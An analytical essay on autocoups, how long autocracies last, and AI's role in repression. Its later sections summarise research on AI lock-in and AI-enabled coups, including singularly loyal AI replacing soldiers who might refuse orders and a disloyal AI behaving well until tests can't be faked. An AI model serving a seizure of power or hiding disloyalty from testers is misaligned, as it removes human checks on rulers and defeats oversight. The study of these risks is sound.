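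Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, uses "autocoup" only for a leader's attempt to stay in office beyond the original limit, so shutting down a parliament isn't enough. The method may be formally legal, and Zhu treats the evasion of term limits as the most common kind of autocoup. By contrast, when Bolivia's courts let President Evo Morales escape a term limit in 2017, Chin and Wright did not count it as a self-coup, because the procedure was constitutional.

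Zhu finds that 64 of the 83 attempts succeeded, or 77 percent. That rate is close to Chin and Wright's, but it is for a much slower process. In 37 of the cases the leader changed the rules to allow re-election, typically through a legislature, a court or a referendum. Leaders who refused to accept an election defeat failed in all three cases Zhu tabulates. The high success rate is therefore poor evidence about how often sudden seizures of power succeed.

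Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, use the widest definition. They include rulers who were already autocrats and then freed themselves from the colleagues who constrained them, partly because a long takeover can turn a democracy into an autocracy, as happened in Venezuela under Hugo Chávez. Zhu excluded 229 of the dataset's 279 leaders because they had gained power without trying to extend their time in office.

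Baturo and Tolstrup's totals average about 1.8 events per leader, so many leaders expanded their power in more than one step. They measure how long takeovers lasted and separately estimate how long leaders had been in office before the first step. Any comparison of speed should include both periods, because the night of a self-coup is short compared with either. In the four cases that follow, Alberto Fujimori of Peru had been president for 20 months when he moved against Congress, Kais Saied of Tunisia for 21 months, and Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea for almost 31. Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah had been emir of Kuwait for less than five months.

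### Peru, 1992

Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 but had no majority in Congress. On the night of 5 April 1992 he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. Troops surrounded Congress and the main courthouse, entered newsrooms, and confined the leaders of both chambers to their homes. The armed forces' joint command publicly backed the president, which decided the outcome within hours.

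Members of the dissolved Congress later swore in the vice-president, Máximo San Román, as the lawful head of state, but no army unit followed him. Polls showed that most Peruvians approved of President Fujimori's action.

Foreign governments had more success. The United States suspended aid, and the Organization of American States pressed for a return to elections. In May 1992 Fujimori promised a vote for a new congress that would write a constitution, and Peruvians elected it in November. They approved the constitution in a referendum in October 1993, almost 19 months after the self-coup. The new constitution allowed Fujimori to run again, and he won a second term in 1995. Zhu dates the autocoup to the constitutional change of 1993, but by the usual definition the self-coup happened on the night of 5 April 1992.

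President Pedro Castillo of Peru attempted a self-coup in December 2022. Around midday, he announced that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. The armed forces and the police refused to support him, ministers resigned, and Congress removed him from office within about two hours. His police escort then took him to a police station, where he was arrested.

### Tunisia, 2021 to 2022

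On the evening of 25 July 2021, after a day of protests against the government and the largest party in parliament, Tunisia's President Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament for 30 days. He cited the constitution's article on emergencies, even though it required parliament to remain in session. A constitutional court could have ruled on the suspension, but politicians had never agreed on its members.

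Soldiers locked the gates of parliament and refused to let in the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, when he arrived in the early hours of 26 July. The dismissed prime minister, Hichem Mechichi, announced later that day that he would hand over power to whomever President Saied chose. Tunisia's powerful trade union federation asked for guarantees but did not call a strike. Saied prevailed on the first night because the army obeyed him, and he avoided a second confrontation because Mechichi and the federation accepted the takeover.

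The rest took a year:

- **August 2021:** Saied extended the suspension of parliament indefinitely.
- **September 2021:** He gave himself the power to legislate by decree.
- **February 2022:** He dissolved the council that oversaw the independence of judges, and replaced it with one under his influence.
- **March 2022:** More than 100 deputies met online and voted to cancel his emergency measures. He dissolved parliament the same day.
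- **July 2022:** Voters approved a new constitution that greatly strengthened the presidency. Only about three in ten took part.

The deputies' vote in March had no effect because it came too late, eight months after Saied's takeover. By then officials were used to taking orders from him, and the security forces had no reason to expect that to change.

### South Korea, December 2024

South Korean President Yoon faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly. According to Australian Outlook's *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*, he declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. The military's decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and placed the media under military control.

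South Korea's constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it. Yoon therefore had to stop 151 of the 300 members from gathering to vote against him. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* reports that he personally told special forces to block the vote, and that soldiers were supposed to arrest the leaders of both main parties. Citizens and parliamentary staff obstructed the troops while members made their way inside, including the speaker, Woo Won-shik, who had to climb a wall.

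At about one in the morning, all 190 Assembly members present voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. More than three hours later, at roughly 4:30, Yoon announced that he would comply, ending the attempt after six hours. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

Accounts differ on who stopped Yoon's attempt to impose martial law in South Korea. OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) stresses that the military balked at using force. The political scientist Kang Won-taek told OPB that one reason was the memory of May 1980, when troops killed large numbers of protesters in Gwangju. The German research institute GIGA argues that Yoon had loyalists in crucial commands and failed only because the opposition and civil society resisted so quickly. In its view, a less amateurish attempt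 might have succeeded.

Both explanations are probably right, because each refusal made the other more effective. Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, later testified that Yoon phoned and ordered him to break down the doors and drag members out, and that he did not carry out the order. That delay gave the members time to vote, and the vote gave every officer a public reason to expect that Yoon would lose. The motion would have failed if soldiers had kept out 40 of the 190 members.

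Yoon had also skipped much of the preparation. Chin and Wright consider it very unusual that he seems to have acted without prior support from his own party's leaders. Two earlier South Korean rulers, Park Chung-hee in 1972 and Chun Doo-hwan in 1980, carried out successful self-coups.

### Kuwait, 2024

Kuwait's emir inherits the throne, but the elected National Assembly could block laws and question ministers. Sheikh Mishal became emir in December 2023 and dissolved the Assembly in February 2024. This was lawful because the constitution allows a dissolution if new elections follow within two months. In April, voters again elected many opponents of the government.

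On 10 May, four days before the new Assembly was due to hold its first session, the emir announced on television that he was dissolving it too. This time he also suspended several articles of the constitution for up to four years, including the one that required new elections. He and the cabinet took over the power to make laws.

When Kuwait's emir closed the Assembly, no crowds confronted the security forces, and the new cabinet took office within two days. Members of the ruling family ran the defence and interior ministries. The emir only needed people who already worked for him to keep obeying, and none of them publicly refused. Earlier emirs had closed the Assembly in 1976 and 1986, each time for more than four years, so Kuwaitis had good reason to expect that the order would hold.

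## How long new autocracies last and how often they are reversed

Keeping power depends on different things than taking it. Kuwait's emir closed the National Assembly in one evening in 2024, but nobody knows yet how long it will stay closed. The Assembly was also closed in 1986, and Kuwaitis elected a new one only in 1992, after a foreign coalition had driven out an Iraqi invasion force.

### Which regimes and rulers last longest

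Political scientists often sort autocracies by whether a group of officers, a ruling party or one person holds power. In a well-known 1999 comparison, Barbara Geddes found that military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, personal dictatorships about 15 and single-party regimes about 23. Geddes explains these differences by each group's incentives. When a junta quarrels, many of its members would rather return to the barracks, where they can keep their careers, than fight each other. A dictator's friends and relatives lose everything when the dictator falls, so they resist giving up power, though the regime often ends when its founder dies. Factions in a ruling party usually do best by staying in office together.

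A regime can outlast its ruler, because one party can stay in power under many leaders. Zhu (2024), in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, compared 72 leaders who stayed in office beyond their original term by illegitimate means with 141 who came to office through a coup. Those who overstayed lasted about 10.8 years on average, and those who took office in a coup lasted about 5.4. Zhu counts the 10.8 years from the day a leader's original term should have ended, so these leaders' total time in power was longer.

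After Zhu controlled for factors such as national wealth and population, coup entrants were 2.42 times as likely as overstayers to lose power by force at any given moment. If overstayers faced a constant 4 percent chance of forcible removal each year, coup entrants would face a chance of about 9.7 percent. After ten years, 66 percent of overstayers would have avoided forcible removal, compared with 36 percent of coup entrants.

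Part of the gap probably reflects which presidents try to overstay. A president who has served a full term has had years to learn which generals will obey, and one who doubts their loyalty may retire on time. Both averages are also higher than a plotter should expect, because Zhu left out anyone who held on for less than six months.

Rulers who take power by force can be hard to overthrow. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, found that dictators who had overthrown an entire regime were three to five times less likely to lose power by force than those who had risen through an irregular change of leader within an existing regime. Their explanation, which resembles Singh's account of coups, is that potential rivals have just watched the new ruler's supporters defeat the old government, so they expect to lose. This protection fades as alliances shift, and it doesn't prevent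 assassination. A child soldier killed Laurent Kabila, who had led a rebellion to take over what became the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

### Why a failed coup can strengthen a dictator

Timoneda and colleagues studied how dictators free themselves from members of their own regime who could restrain them. They used a score from 0 to 1 that combines eight indicators, such as whether the dictator personally controls the security services, promotes officers for loyalty and picks the ruling party's leadership. The score rose by 0.009 on average in years without a coup attempt. It rose by 0.06 when a dictator survived an attempt, almost seven times as much.

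The threat of a coup normally discourages a dictator from purging generals, who may strike first if they expect a purge. After a failed coup, that threat is weaker, and the dictator knows who joined the plot and who stayed loyal. The loyalists have seen that a rival faction could have removed them along with the dictator, so they accept measures they would otherwise have resisted.

Muammar Gaddafi at first governed Libya through a council of 12 officers. In 1974 he gave up his remaining administrative duties, which seemed to reduce his power. After some council members attempted a coup in 1975, he cut the council to five members, and he abolished it two years later.

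Timoneda and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that dictators who are already grabbing power provoke coups, in which case the score would have risen anyway. They compared the same dictator before and after an attempt, and also looked at failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars. Those threats, which come from outside the regime, led to no similar rush to consolidate power. For the 139 failed coups in their data, the estimated increase in the score was between 0.07 and 0.14 in the three years after an attempt, depending on the model. Over the full period, most estimates were about 0.05 and hard to distinguish from zero. A failed coup therefore seems to speed up consolidation more reliably than it raises the level a dictator eventually reaches.

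### How often autocratization reverses

Many would-be autocrats fail to consolidate power. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo et al., 2024) defines a *U-turn* as a case in which a country becomes substantially more democratic within five years of the end of a period of autocratization. It finds 98 U-turns among 204 finished episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2022, or 48 percent. In data through 2023, the figure is 102 out of 198, or 52 percent.

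In the average U-turn, democracy declined for 2.9 years, stayed low for 2.4 and recovered for 3.7, so the recovery began a little over five years after the decline started. In 91 of the 98 cases, the country ended up at least roughly as democratic as before. Countries could recover even after democracy broke down. Of the 44 U-turns that began in democracies, 39 included a period of autocracy.

Those averages mix very different events, including the German occupation of Denmark, India's state of emergency from 1975 to 1977 and Turkey's military government of 1980 to 1983. Soldiers who suspend a parliament for three years leave behind judges, officials and parties that can resume work, but much less of that system is intact after a president has spent those years replacing the judges.

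U-turns seem to have become more common. Since the mid-1990s, 32 of 46 finished episodes have reversed, compared with 66 of 158 before then. But the recent share of 70 percent is probably too high, because it leaves out the slow declines among the 40 episodes still running at the end of 2022. Counting those 40, the share would be 37 percent if none of them reversed and 84 percent if all of them did.

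The main source on how countries reverse autocratization is V-Dem's *U-turns* (2025), a policy brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg. They find that most of the recent U-turns combined institutions that still worked, especially courts and elections, with organised resistance. Fair elections and an independent election authority helped in almost half of the U-turns since 2000. Opposition parties did better when they united early. Mass protests often helped, but sometimes led to harsher repression. Foreign pressure worked only where the country had a strong democratic movement. Legislatures could do very little once autocratization had started, and attempts to remove the leader by irregular means usually ended in breakdown.

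In V-Dem's account, countries that recovered from a democratic decline halted it about four years after it began and reversed it after about six, roughly one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has returned to its earlier level of democracy after more than ten years of autocratization. V-Dem concludes that reversal after a decade is "close to impossible". That may be too strong, because long, gradual declines are typical of recent decades and many have had little time to recover.

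*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, examines countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back after 1994. In nearly 90 percent of them, the regained level of democracy lasted less than five years. Repressive laws can stay in force after the ruler who passed them leaves office, and new governments have reasons to keep their predecessors' powers.

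A country that fails to sustain democracy doesn't necessarily become a durable autocracy, however. Using V-Dem data for 202 countries from 1900 to 2024, Chong and Gradstein found in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* that autocracies' apparent advantage in durability largely disappears after accounting for historical composition. They also found that political polarisation destabilises democracies much more than autocracies. A country may therefore swing between the two without any ruler becoming entrenched.

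### Hungary's election in April 2026

Hungary was a hard test of the ten-year rule. Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed for 16 years, rewritten the constitution and filled the main institutions with loyalists. On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, according to ntv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). Parliament elected Magyar prime minister on 9 May.

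The votes were less lopsided than the seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, notes how closely the result mirrored the previous election.

| Election | Winner | Winner's votes | Winner's seats | Runner-up's votes | Runner-up's seats | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% | 37% | 28% | 70% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 70% | 38% | 26% | 79% |

Hungary's electoral system gives the winner a large bonus in seats, which protects a ruling party only while it remains the most popular. The bonus also gave Magyar's party, Tisza, enough seats to amend the constitution. That takes two thirds of parliament, or 133 votes, and Tisza had eight more than it needed. With nine fewer seats, it could still have governed, but it could not have changed Orbán's constitution without votes from Fidesz or another party.

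Tisza used its majority quickly. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office and applied the limit retroactively, which bars Orbán from returning to the post, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). On 13 July parliament passed an amendment aimed at removing President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024, as ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reported.

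The draft amendment also set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which would end the term of the court's president, Péter Polt. In *Rushed Constitutional Changes Undermine Rule of Law* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the government gave the public five days to comment and bypassed the existing impeachment procedure. It compared the retirement rule to one that Fidesz used in 2011 to force out senior judges, which the European Union's top court found unlawful.

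The constitutional part of Orbán's system could change within three months because he had governed through laws that a two-thirds majority could rewrite. Other parts will take longer because no single vote in parliament can reverse the broad control over commercial media, captured universities and large-scale corruption that Sadurski lists. The new government also has to decide how much of its own advantage to give up. In July a senior Tisza deputy said the party wanted a more proportional electoral system to make it less likely that one party alone would win a constitutional majority, according to HNonline's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos* (2026). In *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?*, Hanson (2026) found broad public support for reversing the Orbán years, but also analysts who warned of a backlash.

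Whether Hungary breaks the ten-year rule will depend on how far its democracy recovers, which V-Dem's scores will begin to show in 2027.

### Can AI stop autocracies from ending?

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that advanced AI could remove most of the causes that have brought regimes down. The table applies that reasoning to six common ways regimes end, including elections, which the paper discusses only in passing.

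| What ends the regime | Example | How AI might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's death | Spain after Francisco Franco, 1975 | AI systems don't age and could preserve the ruler's aims |
| A split in the elite | Idi Amin's coup in Uganda, 1971 | AI systems replace the officers and officials who could defect |
| An election | Hungary, 2026 | A ruler with no reason to fear a revolt can cancel it |
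| A revolt | Libya, 2011 | AI systems watch the population and staff the security forces |
| A war | Nazi Germany, 1945 | Only dominance over all rivals would prevent it |
| Economic failure | The Soviet Union, 1991 | AI systems produce wealth without the population's cooperation |

Removing one cause wouldn't help a ruler much. If each of the six causes had a 2 percent chance per year of ending a ruler's time in power, the total would be about 12 percent, and the average ruler would last a little over eight years (1 ÷ 0.12). Removing one cause would raise that to ten years, and removing five would raise it to fifty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg which found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

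To argue for lock-in, they therefore have to deal with every cause at once. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

People pass on a regime's aims through texts and successors, and the successors reinterpret them. A regime with AGI could instead store an AI system that had learned its founders' aims in detail, and start a fresh copy to judge each new dilemma. Keeping many copies would protect against corruption. If each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupted, most of a set of three would be corrupted about 0.03 percent of the time, and most of a set of five about 0.001 percent.

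The regime would also need AI systems that reliably pursue those aims, so somebody would have to solve misalignment. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a regime without rivals would face an easier version of this problem, because human-level systems would be enough and the regime could run slow, expensive checks. Its systems might still drift from those aims as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the regime could reset them often to a tested state, have fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and have copies that had received the evidence in different orders vote on important decisions. If it feared drift enough, it could halt philosophical and technological progress altogether.

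Loyal AI systems could then run the army, the police and the economy, so that no strike or mutiny would threaten the regime. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that the regime could also control the population, using an extreme case in which one human-level AI system watches each person all the time. They estimate that the computing would have cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or roughly $88,000 per person per year. Watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. But they cite estimates that computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the cost to $7 trillion a year, and they expect that far less surveillance would be enough.

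They conclude that a regime of this kind could last for millions of years. It wouldn't need to be that stable at the start, because it could first secure a few decades and use them to extend its hold. They claim only that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely, and they are less sure that a regime could keep its AI systems loyal than that it could store its aims or defeat opponents.

### Rivals, shared flaws and the people in control

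The argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's major powers agreed to set it up. The dictator of one country would not have that dominance. AI might protect such a ruler from coups and uprisings, but a stronger neighbour could still invade. In the calculation above, if the remaining hazard were 2 percent a year, the average regime would last fifty years, which is entrenchment but not lock-in. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties, which would make global dominance harder to reach.

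Preserving a goal is also harder than preserving a file, because redundant copies protect against errors that occur independently, and copies of one AI system share its flaws. If the original misunderstood the regime's founders in some rare situation, every copy might make the same mistake, and a vote among them would confirm it. Tests can miss such flaws too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that a disloyal system could behave well until it saw something its testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an extremely large number. They propose supervising systems in unfamiliar situations and inspecting their internal computations. They think it more likely than not that a regime willing to pay for it could eventually make its systems transparent enough.

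If the ruler can change the AI systems' orders, so can anyone who steals the ruler's credentials, blackmails the ruler or inherits the position. A coup would no longer require winning over an army, but a split among the few people with access could still bring the regime down. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a regime would need, because one successful attack could do more damage where power is so centralised. A ruler could prevent others from changing the orders by making them permanent, but could not then correct an order that turned out badly.

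## What AI has done for repression so far

The lock-in argument assumes AI that can do any human job. Governments have had much weaker systems for over a decade and used them mainly to watch people and to control what they read and say. The best evidence on whether this works comes from China.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether Chinese police buy more facial-recognition software after unrest, and whether unrest becomes rarer once they have it. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 between public security bodies and facial-recognition firms. They matched these by prefecture, the level of government below the province, with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020.

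Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of recruits went into desk jobs.

Finding out whether the software worked was harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so places with more AI could have more protests even if the AI prevented many of them. Beraja and colleagues got around this with the weather. When unrest is breaking out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people in a given prefecture join in. An algorithm picked the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest. The researchers then checked whether protest-friendly weather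 had less effect where police already owned more AI. Roughly, they found

effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × AI stock

with everything in standard deviations and the AI stock measured from its average. In a prefecture with an average stock, the effect is 0.92. With a stock one standard deviation higher it is 0.69, a quarter less. Police who had bought both AI and cameras saw a larger reduction, of more than half, while cameras without the software made no measurable difference.

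The estimated effect of AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks was about a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the pattern arose because well-run prefectures buy more technology and give people less to protest about, these purchases should have shown it too.

The result is still less certain than the study's design suggests. Although the weather is random, a prefecture's stock of AI isn't, and a prefecture that invested heavily in software may also have recruited more informers. In two of the four versions of the main estimate, the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard. Police with better tools may also have become better at keeping protests out of the news, though the pattern was similar for more and less politically sensitive types of unrest. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its stability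 mainly to AI.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test with data from after 2020. The closest recent evidence makes the technology look less effective. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that the China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests, has recorded a continuing rise in dissent while surveillance has deepened. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because Beraja and colleagues compared prefectures, and unrest could have risen everywhere but risen less where police had more AI. But it suggests that any effect is too small to outweigh grievances such as unpaid wages and land seizures.

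### What the digital repression index measures

The most recent worldwide figures come from Feldstein and Joshi's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026). Between 2021 and 2025, the number of countries above the mean level of digital repression rose from 86 to 91, and the average score rose from 0.12 to 0.16. Feldstein and Joshi call the spread of AI "a big factor" in the rise, but they don't test that claim.

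*Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2026) combines experts' ratings on eight measures into a single score, using factor analysis to find what the ratings have in common. Six of the measures cover how often a government blocks websites, shuts down the internet, shuts down social media and arrests people for political posts, and how heavily it censors and monitors social media. The other two cover false information that the government and the main parties spread at home.

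Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues (2026), who run the underlying survey, explain in the *Digital Society Survey Codebook* that scores on each question typically lie between −5 and 5, with zero close to the average for all countries and years. If the combined index has a similar scale, an increase of 0.04 is very small. They also warn that estimates shift slightly from one edition to the next, partly because the experts change.

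None of the eight questions is about AI. A ministry that pays thousands of clerks to read posts could get the same monitoring score as one that uses a language model. AI could even lower a country's score by letting its government delete individual posts instead of shutting down the whole internet. The index also leaves out street cameras and facial recognition, so it doesn't cover the purchases that Beraja and colleagues studied.

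The rise has other plausible causes. Internet freedom declined for the 15th consecutive year in 2025 (Vesteinsson and Baker, 2025, *Freedom on the Net 2025*), and most of those years came before ChatGPT. *Understanding the Incentives Driving Digital Repression* shows that governments use more digital repression the more authoritarian they are. Because 44 countries became more autocratic in 2025, the index would probably have gone up without any new technology.

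### Four jobs that AI does for governments

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the money and labour that authoritarian practices require, but doesn't create those practices. How much it helps depends on the task.

**Sifting communications.** Suppose a security service intercepts a million messages a day and an analyst can read a thousand. The service would need 1,000 analysts to read everything, but only ten if software could discard 99 percent of the messages as harmless. Feldstein and Joshi add that AI agents can search bank records, location data and drone footage in the same way, and that falling prices are bringing this within reach of poorer governments. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes a case uncovered by OpenAI in which users had ChatGPT debug a tool for monitoring social media and write promotional material about sending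 the results to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests abroad. OpenAI banned the accounts. The case shows that people building surveillance tools find chatbots useful, but it doesn't show how well the finished tool worked.

**Identifying protesters.** Facial recognition compares a face on camera with a database of identity photographs. Police can use it to work out who was at a demonstration and visit them at home later, instead of arresting them on the spot. Carrozza and colleagues describe how the authorities in Xinjiang combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. Identifying protesters is the only one of the four jobs with a good estimate of its effect on unrest.

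**Censorship.** A list of banned words is easy to evade with misspellings and puns, but a trained AI system can often recognise a forbidden topic from its context. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* reports that Russia's Oculus system filters text automatically and helps the authorities monitor people who share restricted material.

Repression can also make automated censorship less accurate. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so the text a government collects is less useful for training AI to recognize dissent. In an experiment with Chinese data, AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. Accuracy fell further in crises, when people began to say what they really thought. This may be less of a problem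 for newer language models, since developers can train them on uncensored text from abroad.

**Propaganda.** AI makes convincing text, voices and video cheap to produce. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* cites reports that Venezuela may have used synthetic newscasters, and that AI-driven manipulation appeared around elections in Bangladesh, Turkey, Brazil and Argentina. These reports describe what people produced but don't show that it changed anyone's mind or vote, so the evidence that AI has helped repression is weakest for propaganda.

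### Errors, evasion and reluctant enforcers

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that prediction has a built-in weakness as a tool of dictatorship, which the paper calls the "calibration dilemma". Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which the police act. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, who may become opponents as a result, while raising it leaves more real opponents free to organise.

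The problem is severe because serious opponents are rare. In a hypothetical country of ten million adults where 10,000 are organising against the government, only one adult in a thousand is a serious opponent.

| Threshold | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| High (catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9,990 |

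At the low threshold, more than nine in ten of the people flagged are innocent. The high threshold misses half the organisers, and its list still has about two innocent people for every organiser.

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two settings, tightening at sensitive moments and loosening after a backlash. Their example is China's "zero covid" policy. Local officials enforced lockdowns for nearly three years, protests spread across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government abandoned most of the restrictions. The episode shows that heavy surveillance didn't prevent a national protest movement, but it is weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma, because people were angry about the lockdowns and would have been however accurately software had sorted them.

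A lot depends on how far accuracy can improve. A system that caught 99 percent of the organisers and wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of everyone else would flag 9,900 organisers and 999 innocent people, which many dictators would accept. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that better engineering can't remove the dilemma, because people adapt by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats, while local officials manipulate the figures their superiors judge them by. They are probably right that errors will never disappear, but a ruler only needs them to be rare enough to tolerate.

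Some rulers may not mind the errors much. In *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, the University of Georgia's summary of the research, Anastasopoulos says much of AI's value to a dictator comes from people believing that it sees everything, which he calls a bluff. While people believe it, a wrongful arrest may frighten the neighbours as much as a correct one. Once people learn how to evade the system, it frightens them less.

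Even a regime with perfect information needs people to act on it. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that these enforcers can still shirk, disobey or defect. With a perfect surveillance system, President Yoon could have located every member of South Korea's National Assembly in 2024, but the system could not have made his special forces commander drag them out. Until AI can replace such people, it does little to solve the problem of unreliable enforcers, which has defeated most failed self-coups.

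### What opponents gain from the same tools

Feldstein and Joshi argue that new technology also helps people organise and expose corruption. They write that protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh used smartphones and social media to force leaders from office, and that channels outside the state-controlled media and revelations about corruption helped to defeat Orbán in Hungary. *Exposing State Repression*, a study of what Chinese protesters post online, found that 26.4 percent of those who mentioned repression used language meant to mobilise others, compared with 8.6 percent of those who didn't.

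All of this evidence is about phones and social media, and none of it isolates the effect of AI. AI that reads text may help both the state and its opponents, since a small newsroom sorting a million leaked documents can use the same language models as a ministry sorting a million intercepted messages. AI that identifies people, such as facial recognition, probably favours whoever runs the state. Activists can use it to identify a masked policeman, but they have no national database of identity photographs, no network of street cameras and no power to make a telephone company hand over its records.

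### Whether any stage has become shorter

Less unrest and more censorship are signs of stronger control, not faster consolidation. So far there is no good evidence that AI has shortened the stage in which elected leaders dismantle checks on their power. The fastest recent cases didn't depend on AI. Bukele needed a legislative majority to remove El Salvador's judges, and Trump needed a Congress that stopped supervising him.

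The time needed to build a surveillance state has probably fallen. Carrozza and colleagues note that China took decades to build its own, and conclude that AI offers more of a shortcut to aspiring autocracies than to established ones. Other governments can now buy large parts of a surveillance state ready-made. For example, Freedom House (2025) reported that Pakistan had installed censorship technology from a firm that helps maintain China's national filtering system. Repression in China also helps create the suppliers. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning police contracts in places with recent unrest.

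Building a surveillance system faster speeds up consolidation only if surveillance was what delayed it. Suppose a ruler needs ten years to build a surveillance system and eight to fill the security services with loyalists, and does both at once. Buying the surveillance system in two years cuts the total from ten years to eight, because filling the security services still takes eight. China's system also relies on neighbourhood committees and local officials, which no foreign supplier can provide.

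AI may have done more to keep rulers in power than to help them gain it sooner, though the gain from current tools could be modest. In the earlier calculation with six causes of downfall, if AI cut the risk of revolt by a quarter, a ruler's total risk of losing power would fall from 12 to 11.5 percent a year, and the average ruler would last about four months longer. This estimate is generous because it applies the Chinese result on local protests to revolutions, which are much harder to prevent.

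To measure speed directly, researchers would need to know when each government bought, installed and first used its AI tools. They could then compare the risk over time of democratic breakdown, and later of the ruler losing power, in countries that had the tools and similar countries that did not yet. Some of this data exists. Beraja and colleagues drew on a Carnegie bibliography of surveillance deals in 75 countries and identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition firms. But a signed contract doesn't show when the cameras started working, and a ruler who is already planning a crackdown is more likely to sign one. Comparing countries whose equipment arrived early with countries where technical problems delayed it would reduce that bias.

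Existing indices don't measure how fast AI is helping repression. *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding*, by Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, scores 27 countries only on how vulnerable they are, from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China. It would be more informative to measure shorter intervals, such as the hours between a protest and the first arrests, before and after a city installs facial recognition, but the police hold most of those records.

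## How more capable AI could shorten a seizure of power

Today's AI can help a ruler find opponents, but people still have to arrest them, and those people can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do their jobs too. They describe systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots that could replace soldiers. In April 2025 they considered such systems far beyond existing AI, though many researchers and company leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

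Such AI would matter partly because so many copies could run at once. Davidson and colleagues use a forecast that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion human-level workers (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³). Because software can work around the clock, they estimate that this would be equivalent to five million to fifty billion human employees.

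For comparison, about 20 million people worldwide do research and development full time. The low estimate is a quarter of that number, and the high estimate is 2,500 times that number. Davidson and colleagues find the upper end more plausible, but arguments that rely on overwhelming numbers are much weaker at the lower end.

### Substitutes for human supporters

A president who wants to break the law needs people who will go along with it. An AI workforce could replace those people and be *singularly loyal*, obeying one leader or a small group. Davidson and colleagues expect public pressure for AI systems that follow the law, but they doubt that it will always prevail. A commander-in-chief can argue, with some justification, that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. Good rules are also hard to write. For example, someone would have to decide in advance which side military robots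 should believe if a president and a supreme court accuse each other of violating the constitution. In a war, a government may deploy the robots before anyone has decided.

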